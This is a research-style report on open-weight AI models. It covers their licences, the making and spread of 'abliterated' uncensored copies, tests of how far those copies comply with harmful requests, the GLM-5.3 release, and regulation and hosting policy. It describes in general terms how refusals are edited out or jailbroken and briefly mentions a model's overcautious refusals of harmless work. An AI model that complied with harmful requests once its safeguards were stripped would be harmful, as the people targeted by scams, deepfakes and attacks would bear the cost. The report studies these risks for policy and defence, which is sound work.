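A short lag puts more pressure on developers of open models than on developers of closed ones. A customer who needs the strongest available model has to use a closed service and accept any refusals and account checks that come with it. A customer who can accept a model a few months behind can choose among several open ones of similar quality. Meta's Muse Glimmer competes directly with the largest Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters and had been available under Apache 2.0 for four months when Muse Glimmer appeared. If Meta had kept the Llama licence, customers would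 have had a reason to prefer Google's model.

### Who earns the money

Businesses used guarded closed services far more than would be expected if safeguards were simply a competitive disadvantage. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models handled 13% of businesses' AI workloads in mid-2025, down from 19% six months earlier. Nearly all the rest went to guarded closed services from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These figures are rough because they came from a survey of technical leaders, and Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, but the gap is too large for a moderate bias to explain.

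Open models did better among the developers who use OpenRouter. A study of 100 trillion word fragments that passed through the marketplace (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models had reached about a third of usage by late 2025. Roughly half of the text they processed was role-play, in which users write stories or converse with fictional characters. Role-play users have more reason than most to avoid refusals, so this is some evidence that lighter safeguards win customers in that part of the market, though open models are also cheaper, which matters to anyone who generates long stories. OpenRouter's customers can switch between models at will and are unlikely to be typical of businesses as a whole.

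Neither source shows whether businesses pay for the safeguards themselves, since a bank that uses a closed service also gets a stronger model, technical support and a supplier it can sue. Google clearly believes that businesses care about safety, since it offers them Gemma 4 as a "trusted, transparent foundation". But a company that wants to avoid embarrassing output doesn't particularly need a licence that forbids others to misuse the model. Demand for safe products may therefore give developers a reason to keep refusal training and filters, but not use restrictions.

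### Separating ethical limits from commercial ones

A developer may avoid a licence because of its forbidden uses, its commercial conditions or just its unfamiliar wording. The Llama licence had all three, so its replacement by Apache 2.0 doesn't show which of them developers objected to. The licence changes at DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are more informative.

DeepSeek's old licence already allowed free commercial use by companies of any size, so moving to MIT removed the forbidden uses and the custom wording but hardly changed anyone's commercial rights. DeepSeek gave the wording as its reason for the move. It did not report that any customer had wanted a forbidden use, and most of the questions in its FAQ were about other things. If that account is right, use restrictions would cause much less trouble in a licence that lawyers already knew, which is what McDuff and colleagues hope to achieve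 with standard clauses. However, a company has an obvious reason to give a bland explanation, and developers may also have disliked the bans.

Moonshot AI instead kept ethical terms to a minimum and accepted the drawbacks of an unfamiliar licence to protect its revenue. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold of 20 million dollars "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Yet hosts were offering K3 within hours, so a strong enough model can evidently attract them despite an awkward licence. Google and Meta could have accepted some loss of adoption to keep their use restrictions, as Moonshot AI did for its commercial terms, but they seem to have valued the restrictions less than the users they expected to gain.

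The evidence therefore fits the view that developers drop use restrictions because the restrictions bring in no money and add a burden that rivals don't impose. It cannot show how much of that burden came from the restrictions themselves, or how many users Llama and Gemma lost because of them. It counts against the ideas that users refuse all models with custom licences and that competition removes every ethical provision.

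A developer could test how use restrictions affect adoption by releasing the same model with and without them and comparing who adopts each version. DeepSeek came close in March 2025, when it released an updated V3 under the MIT licence three months after releasing the original with use restrictions. Commenters noted the licence change in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. Because the update also changed the model, any difference in adoption could have come from either the model or the licence.

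## 2025 to 2026: uncensored copies and unrestricted commercial services

Google and Meta no longer forbid particular uses of their newest open models, but both still release them with safeguards. People who dislike the safeguards can download an uncensored derivative or pay a company to run one. Researchers can count these models fairly well, but they know much less about what people do with them. They have even less evidence of harm that a guarded model would have prevented.

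### How many uncensored models exist

Counts of uncensored models from 2025 and 2026 range from about 3,500 to 11,600, mostly because each covers something different. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose name, tags or model card contained words that suggest missing safeguards, and found 8,608 repositories after excluding image generators and other models that don't write text. That total could be too high or too low. The search terms included "role-play", which also matches interactive fiction models that may still refuse to help with a crime, and the search missed derivatives whose makers didn't disclose that they had removed safeguards.

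In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped 17,104 models on Hugging Face, recording which ones people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others, and what data they had used. They labelled 1,218 of the models as uncensored, along with 89 datasets that contained toxic text or had all refusals removed. A program then used the connections to estimate whether each remaining model had safeguards. One model's page, for example, didn't mention safeguards but listed a toxic dataset among its training material. The program identified 11,598 uncensored models, and the researchers confirmed the label for all 84 that they checked at random.

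Their definition covers any model without safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most popular model in their count is the base version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, with over 19 million downloads. Many developers use it as a starting point for ordinary products, so its downloads are weak evidence of demand for models modified to remove refusals.

NPR reported in 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024 (WYSU, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Abliteration is the popular name for removing refusals with the kind of edit that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. A research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, supported by the Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods.

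The other figures come from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that automates the editing. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Weidmann campaigns for unrestricted models and may want his tool to look popular.

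| Source | What the count covers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including base models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories with words that suggest missing safeguards | 8,608 |
| NPR, on WYSU | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Models made with his program | over 3,500 |

The counts overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. They also include many near-identical files, because people often publish the same model in several compressed versions.

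In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads, and the "top 20" (presumably the top 20%) for nearly 86%. More than half of the models came in a format designed for ordinary computers, but the most downloaded files were the uncompressed ones, which need more memory. Some of those downloads may come from people who want to make further derivatives.

Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face counts every download, so someone who rents a new machine each day and loads the same model on it adds one to the total each time. It publishes no download figures for some repositories, and it can't count copies that people share elsewhere.

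### What uncensored models will do, and how well

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on requests for election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways to evade regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, while unmodified models complied with 19.2%. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as others with 70 billion. Someone with a modest computer can therefore run a model that rarely refuses, although a small model will usually give worse answers than a large one. The test measured only compliance, not whether the answers would work.

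The Financial Times ran a smaller test with Alice, a company that checks AI models for developers. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The newspaper itself also removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. Alice sells this kind of work, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the newspaper's own attempt supports Alice's claim that removing refusals now takes little skill. Google told the newspaper that all open models face the same technical problem and that it evaluates its own models for safety before launch.

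Uncensored models usually lose little general ability, but they can lose more on some tasks. One user compared the original Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters to an abliterated version with about 216,000 downloads. On a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 84.4% to 83.8%, which could be chance. On questions where a popular belief is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body, it fell from 58.3% to 51.4% under one scoring method and from 40.3% to 34.5% under another. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024. Abliteration may make a model more agreeable in general, so that it accepts common misconceptions more readily.

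This was a single comparison, and the modified model's maker had called the edit crude, so a more careful one might do less damage. Larger models are also harder to edit, and editing sometimes degrades the largest ones. These problems would matter most for models strong enough to help a skilled attacker, one of which became a test case in 2026.

### GLM-5.3: a delayed release

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400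 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the company's own test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 but below the two American models, which scored 78.0 and 76.5. All the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from training after the main run.

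Z.ai described the new ability as "emergent" and wrote that it had developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had also deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, so it almost certainly expected some improvement.

Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows commercial reuse, according to Fame Systems (2026). Z.ai had already acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use them. The model's page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

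GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so few of the people who downloaded it can have run it at home. Tse and colleagues, whose risk framework Z.ai helped to write, argue that misuse of the largest open models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. But people without those resources can use such a model if a company edits it, rents the computers and sells access.

### Abliteration.ai sells an uncensored version

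Mainstream hosts had mostly stayed out of this business. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on the marketplace OpenRouter. Around the start of September 2026, less than two weeks after Z.ai's delay was due to end, the startup Abliteration.ai began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had abliterated itself. The company, founded in 2025 and based in Palo Alto, advertises AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers can use the model in a web browser or connect their own software to it, but they can't download the modified weights.

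Abliteration.ai defends the product as a tool for security testing. Its customers may want to attack their own systems before a criminal does, or to test how an AI agent responds to malicious instructions. A model that refuses to imitate an attacker is little use for either. A co-founder identified as Devon said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

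The service still has some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm and can't generate images or video. Customers can add their own rules through an optional moderation layer. The company was also working on ways to prevent violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

Weak identity checks undermine the company's defence, because the product is a security tool only if security testers use it. Without checks, the company cannot tell a bank's own testers from someone planning to steal from the bank. Because the company hosts the model, it could still introduce checks, keep logs and close suspicious accounts. If it chose to do so, its model would be easier to police than a downloaded one.

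Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expected a grey market of companies selling other developers' models with the safeguards removed. Some security firms find uncensored models valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model.

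Abliteration.ai hopes to attract customers who are frustrated, with good reason, by models that refuse harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many users complained about such refusals in cybersecurity and biology. They could also switch to a guarded model that makes fewer mistaken refusals, and nobody has published figures showing how many chose an uncensored one.

If Z.ai had used an OpenRAIL licence, Abliteration.ai would have had to pass the use restrictions on to its customers. The company is also much easier to find than an anonymous hobbyist because it trades openly from California. But Z.ai would still have faced doubts about whether copyright covers model weights, and it might have had trouble showing that the licence forbade security testing.

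### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, Wright (2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September. Simple attacks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic's researchers also made an abliterated version and ran both models through three public sets of harmful requests. The original scored about 90% for refusal on each set, while the abliterated version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic reported that the abliterated version had no significant loss of ability.

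Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous. Wright argues that American fears about open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. He contrasts Anthropic with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks open weights are easier to safeguard because more people can inspect them. Still, academic researchers found a similar collapse in refusals in smaller models from many developers, so Anthropic's motives are a weak reason to doubt that result. Outsiders have more reason to seek independent confirmation that the model lost no ability, because large models have sometimes lost some.

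Z.ai's delay evidently didn't produce refusals that could withstand editing, which no other developer has managed either. The delay could still have helped by giving the security partners two weeks to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. How much it helped depends on how many flaws they fixed, which tests of refusals can't measure.

### Grok and other guarded models that comply

A company that runs a closed service can also choose loose limits. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on xAI's own servers, and in 2025 xAI began offering a "spicy" setting for sexual images and video. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Many of the pictures appeared in public replies to the victims' own posts.

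After a public outcry and official inquiries in several countries, xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers, then announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Users had not needed to modify a model or know how one works to make these images. They had a convenient tool with weak limits and an audience for the results. Because the model was closed, xAI could tighten the limits for everyone, but it had not used that control to prevent the abuse.

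Tests of text models also suggest that open and closed models differ less than people might expect while the safeguards are in place. In July 2026 a counter-terrorism group published a pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests whether models will help with terrorism. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, including two uncensored derivatives. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers on 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse it had identified. Each model answered each request once, with no follow-up questions or attempts to trick it.

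The models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Around a third of all answers gave more help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack than an ordinary web search would. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about topics such as avoiding detection. They complied 17% of the time when the user openly intended harm and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research.

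Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and the Chinese developer MiniMax was close behind. So an open-weight model can refuse requests as reliably as a leading closed one, at least until someone modifies it. The two uncensored derivatives complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The pilot covered only four closed models and a fraction of the planned topics, so it can't establish how closed models in general compare with open ones. It also probably underestimates what a persistent user could get, since real users can rephrase a question or continue a conversation. Other testers have used such methods to get past the safeguards of unmodified open models. According to Wright, Moonshot AI was investigating a report by outside researchers in September 2026 that two of its Kimi models could be talked into giving instructions for bioweapons and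 planning assassinations.

### What people use uncensored models for

Researchers can't observe private use, so they rely on public products, forum posts and what users say about themselves. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and identified the models behind 188 web applications, 52 of which used uncensored models. On GitHub, they also found 229 open-source applications built on such models.

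The most common reported uses are sexual role-play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and writing malicious code. One service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Some customers will evidently pay for fewer restrictions, but these figures don't show whether they switched from a guarded service.

Lin and colleagues class sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercrime, along with hacking and malicious code. Some of the material they found involved children, which is a serious crime in many countries. But in many places, adults can legally write sexual fiction about other adults. The 52 applications they counted are all built on uncensored models, but only some of what these services do is therefore criminal, and the share is unknown.

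Lin and colleagues also found that at least 25.5% of the open-weight uncensored models behind these applications were being used in ways that broke their licence terms. They examined what the applications offered, whereas the earlier audits of licence drift could only establish that terms had gone missing. As in those audits, the researchers identified the breaches from their own reading of the licences, and no court has ruled on them.

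Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. This is better evidence of criminal interest than download counts, but it can't show how many crimes followed.

NPR's report on WYSU adds individual cases. A member of a chat room that supports the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls was referred to a tool that removes refusals. Several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. The first case rests on an anonymous boast, and nothing indicates whether the person on the cybercrime forum used the tool.

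### What is known about harm

To show that removing safeguards caused harm, an investigator would have to establish that someone used an uncensored model, that its answers contributed to the harm, and that a guarded model or a web search would not have done just as well. No public study of text models has established all of this for a representative set of crimes.

The group behind the counter-terrorism benchmark also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help. By July 2026, the list included more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of these attacks might have succeeded without AI. The list covers AI tools in general, and NPR notes that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots with their safeguards in place, so uncensored models can't be assumed to account for these cases.

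Attacks with open models pose a similar problem. Axios reports that in August 2026 researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attack and the ones that CrowdStrike linked to a DeepSeek model are evidence that criminals or spies use open models, but neither account shows that anyone had to remove refusals first. In the pilot benchmark, many unmodified models complied with harmful requests.

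In September 2026 Anthropic reported that over eight months people had made several attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons or software for conventional weapons. No company can compile such a report about private copies of an uncensored model, so the published cases probably understate misuse of open models compared with closed ones, and nobody can calculate by how much.

The best evidence of serious harm still concerns images, because the Internet Watch Foundation has examined the criminal material directly. For text, reports mostly describe attempts and claims. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the Nebraska consortium, told NPR that he worried more about models encouraging users than giving them information. He had seen abliterated models respond to a bomb plot with cheerful approval, and feared the effect on someone with nobody else to talk to. Removing refusals may therefore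 be dangerous even when the model provides only facts that a search engine would, although Hunter's concern is based on demonstrations, not a study of users.

### What legitimate users gain

Security work is the clearest legitimate use. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's test agents after commercial models refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The safeguards on the American models evidently did not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one carrying it out. Because Hugging Face had the weights of GLM-5.2, it could continue without waiting for a provider to approve its account.

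Nothing in these reports suggests that Hugging Face had to uncensor GLM-5.2. The case is therefore stronger evidence for open weights and more accurate refusals than for removing refusals altogether. A closed provider could offer some of the same benefit by verifying its customers and giving security teams a less restricted model, though a team under attack may not have time to apply.

Other users have more reason to want a model that never refuses. Police may want to simulate a terrorist attack, as Hunter suggested, and researchers who study how models behave without safeguards need such models to test. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, sees a use for them in catching criminals, even though his company helped the Financial Times publicise the dangers. Novelists who write about violence and adults who write sexual fiction for themselves also benefit. Their needs are less urgent than those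 of hospitals or security teams, but their use is also less likely to hurt anyone.

Weidmann objects on political grounds to a very small group of companies deciding what is acceptable to ask. He fears that powerful institutions will keep unrestricted models for themselves while everyone else gets only restricted ones, and he regards criminal use as unavoidable because AI is a tool. People who share his worry about concentrated power can still disagree about the remedy, because publishing a guarded model also puts AI outside the control of a few companies, and the victims of a scam or a sexual deepfake get no say in whether an uncensored version is worth the harm.

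## 2025 to 2026: release practice, hosting rules and law

Once a company is selling an uncensored copy of a model, the original developer's safety training and licence can do little to stop it. Since 2025, developers, hosting sites and legislators have been trying measures that don't depend on either. Some developers are more careful about whether to publish weights, hosting sites refuse certain files, and new laws bind people who never accepted a licence. These measures work best on businesses that a regulator or a bank can find, and barely affect someone who already has the files.

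### Deciding whether to release

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai published a framework for deciding whether to release a model's weights. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities are close to the strongest available. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge such a model by what a well-funded outsider could turn it into. Their own team should train away the refusals, fine-tune the model for harmful tasks and then measure what the result can do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. The framework sets a lower threshold for danger for open models because their developers can't count filters and account checks as part of the product's safety, as closed developers can. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed service may therefore be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

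The judgement depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a model that can help design a virus is less dangerous if the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining these factors and ask for a "holistic judgment", so two conscientious teams could reach different conclusions about the same model.

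Suppose a laboratory trains a model that is good at finding security flaws, then removes its refusals and gives it hacking tools. If the altered model adds little to what people can already do with existing tools, it belongs in the framework's green zone, and the laboratory can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a channel for reporting problems.

If the altered model finds serious flaws much faster than anything else people can download, it probably belongs in the yellow zone. The laboratory can offer the model through its own servers, give vetted security firms early access, or restrict downloads to approved users. Meanwhile, the laboratory tries to reduce the risk and tests the model again. It may still publish the weights later.

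A model is in the red zone if it crosses a line fixed in advance, such as being able to break into a power company's network without expert help. The laboratory then suspends the release. If it discovers the ability only after publication, it has to rely on hosting sites to delete their copies and likely targets to strengthen their defences, but the model stays in circulation.

Z.ai is partly describing its own conduct in the framework, which uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a careful staged release and cites Z.ai's own announcement as the source. The framework gives no results from tests on a modified GLM-5.3, although its own standard makes those results decisive. A startup was selling an uncensored version within weeks of the release.

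The framework assumes that safeguards will be removed, but it can't stop a competitor from skipping the tests. Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025 and found no common standard for open releases, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had recently released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but none for testing dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open each model only as far as the evidence of its safety allows. Without a shared standard, a staged release mostly gives defenders more time, but only until someone publishes an equally capable model.

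### Safety cards

Chae and colleagues want to improve the information people receive after a model is released. In the 500 model cards they examined, the amount of safety information depended mainly on who had made the model. Cards for 288 models covered information security, and cards for 256 covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The cards rarely included a standard disclosure of whether a model had been trained on another model's output, so downstream developers couldn't tell where its refusals came from.

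Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the models and synthetic data behind a release, explain where its safety behaviour came from, and report its safety test results. A hospital choosing between two derivative models could see from the cards that nobody had retested one of them after fine-tuning. They also propose standard templates for use policies.

Safety cards would help people who ignore provisions because they don't know about them, and companies that weaken refusals by accident. They would have no effect on someone who uploads an uncensored model and leaves the card blank, unless the hosting site required a completed card.

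### What hosting sites forbid

Hugging Face had no suitable content policy in the summer of 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned this text generator on over 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), the site's chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it with one click, but staff eventually blocked it completely.

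One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used GPT-4chan to study or detect hate speech. Gorwa and Veale think this mix of uses makes models harder to moderate than ordinary posts. A single abusive picture may distress the people who see it, but a model can keep producing such pictures automatically. Its harmful uses also may not be obvious from the file.

Hugging Face now bans sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and fraud, among other things. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk of people using their files to generate harmful material. The site can remove files and suspend accounts, and users can appeal. GitHub forbids projects designed for making sexually explicit media of people without their consent, and considers how a project is configured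 and marketed.

Hugging Face lists thousands of abliterated models, so it evidently doesn't regard missing refusals as a violation in themselves. Pages can be tagged as unsuitable for some audiences, and visitors to a tagged page see a warning that they can dismiss with one click. The warning keeps people from seeing such material by surprise, but it doesn't stop anyone who wants the model.

Enforcement has been weak even against material that the policy clearly forbids. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined popular image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, which are web pages where visitors can run a model without downloading it. Investigators uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine leading models complied, and only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. Of the user requests monitored,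 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise somebody. These figures don't describe the site as a whole, because image editing is where one would expect this kind of abuse.

A Space runs on a server, so a filter there would apply to every visitor, unlike a filter shipped with a download. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such images, which weakens the argument that a host cannot police its Spaces.

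### Pressure from payment firms

Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, relies on payment processors to sell the internal currency that users spend on generating pictures. After the processors demanded stricter rules, the site banned several kinds of extreme content and made images of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site still lost its card processor on 23 May 2025.

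That month Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people, citing payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A rival site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted models of celebrities and also restricted pornographic models in general. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes the restrictions on pornographic models to pressure from payment firms. These firms can therefore push out legal material along with abusive material, without a decision by a legislature or a court.

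Users moved many of the banned files elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a website where people could enter the name or old address of a deleted Civitai model and get a link to a copy on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of its policy.

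Hosting rules can reduce casual misuse and make abusive models harder to sell. They also partly compensate for ignored licences, because a host can remove a file even if its uploader never read the terms. But one site's ban has much less effect if another site accepts the same files.

### Use restrictions and the EU exemption

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers who put a general-purpose model on the European market, including by uploading it for download. They must normally keep technical records for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The Act exempts developers of some open models from these three duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

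To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must not charge for any of this and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Models with "systemic risk" can't qualify. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

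The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, explained these conditions in guidelines published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

Under the guidelines, a licence can still qualify if it forbids uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate to the risk and do not unfairly target particular groups. The Commission makes no similar allowance for commercial limits. An earlier paragraph of the guidelines seems to rule out all use restrictions, since it allows only conditions about attribution and about sharing the model on similar terms. The table applies the guidelines to licences from earlier years, and the results are inferences,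 not official decisions.

| Licence | Relevant term | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | None | Qualifies |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | 13 forbidden uses | Uncertain, since the blanket ban on medical advice may be disproportionate |
| Llama 3.2 | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Does not qualify |
| Devstral 2 | No rights above 20 million dollars in monthly revenue | Does not qualify |
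| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for large hosts | Does not qualify |

The Commission is more tolerant of ethical restrictions than of commercial ones, but developers have been dropping ethical restrictions and adding commercial ones. The exemption is probably too small an incentive to reverse this, because it only saves some paperwork. A developer who uses an MIT licence saves the same paperwork without having to defend a list of forbidden uses.

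The guidelines also affect gated downloads, where a developer asks for personal details first. The developer may verify users for safety or security reasons, but the Commission treats collecting personal data for any other purpose like charging a price, so the developer would lose the exemption.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who modifies a model usually takes on none of these duties. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other.

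Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that limit. The long fine-tuning attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 1/1,800 as much text as their original training. Since the computing needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the amount of text, the attack would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach the limit. Editing out the refusal direction requires no training.

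The Commission could still argue that an uncensored version of a systemic-risk model changes the risk significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But it tells developers in its FAQ that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes therefore avoids a provider's obligations, and a company that removes refusals probably does too. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, and says its approach may change.

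A modifier who became the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order them to recall a model from the market. A recall order could shut down a hosted service but would not affect copies already downloaded.

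### The European ban on undressing tools

The EU has been much stricter about sexually abusive material. An amending law of 8 July 2026, identified in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* as Regulation 2026/1744, added bans to the AI Act on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break them risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

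Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the ban on intimate images also covers providers that never intended their systems to produce them. It applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report.

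For open image models, much depends on what counts as a significant modification. Anyone running Stable Diffusion in 2022 could leave out its filter, which seems too easy to count as one. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of pornographic pictures after its developer had filtered such material out of the training data looks much more significant. Developers who filter their training data may therefore have a better defence than those who rely on a separate filter. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

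A ban can prevent careless products from outcompeting careful ones, because every company that offers such a system in the EU faces the same rule. It also covers people who remove safeguards and put the result on the market. It applies to organisations that use a system only if they use it to make the forbidden images. The Act's definition of such users excludes people acting privately, so criminal law has to deal with someone who generates the images at home.

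Early enforcement was patchy. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU on the ban's first day. One day is too short to judge the ban, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia also had not appointed regulators 15 months after the deadline. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps out of their stores, search results and social networks. These companies could limit the apps' spread even when the developers are hard to find.

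### California, Congress and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. Providers must add a hidden mark to the output that identifies it as AI-generated. If a provider licenses its system to others, the contract must require them to keep the system able to add this mark, and the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the marking.

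An open developer can write this term into a licence, but revoking the licence doesn't delete downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues point out that people can run a downloaded model without the software that adds the marks, and can remove marking built into the weights by fine-tuning or editing them. A 2025 amendment partly addresses this by forbidding hosting sites, from January 2027, to knowingly offer generative systems that don't add the marks, but it won't reach private copies. California's separate Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but it mainly applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which leaves out most open models.

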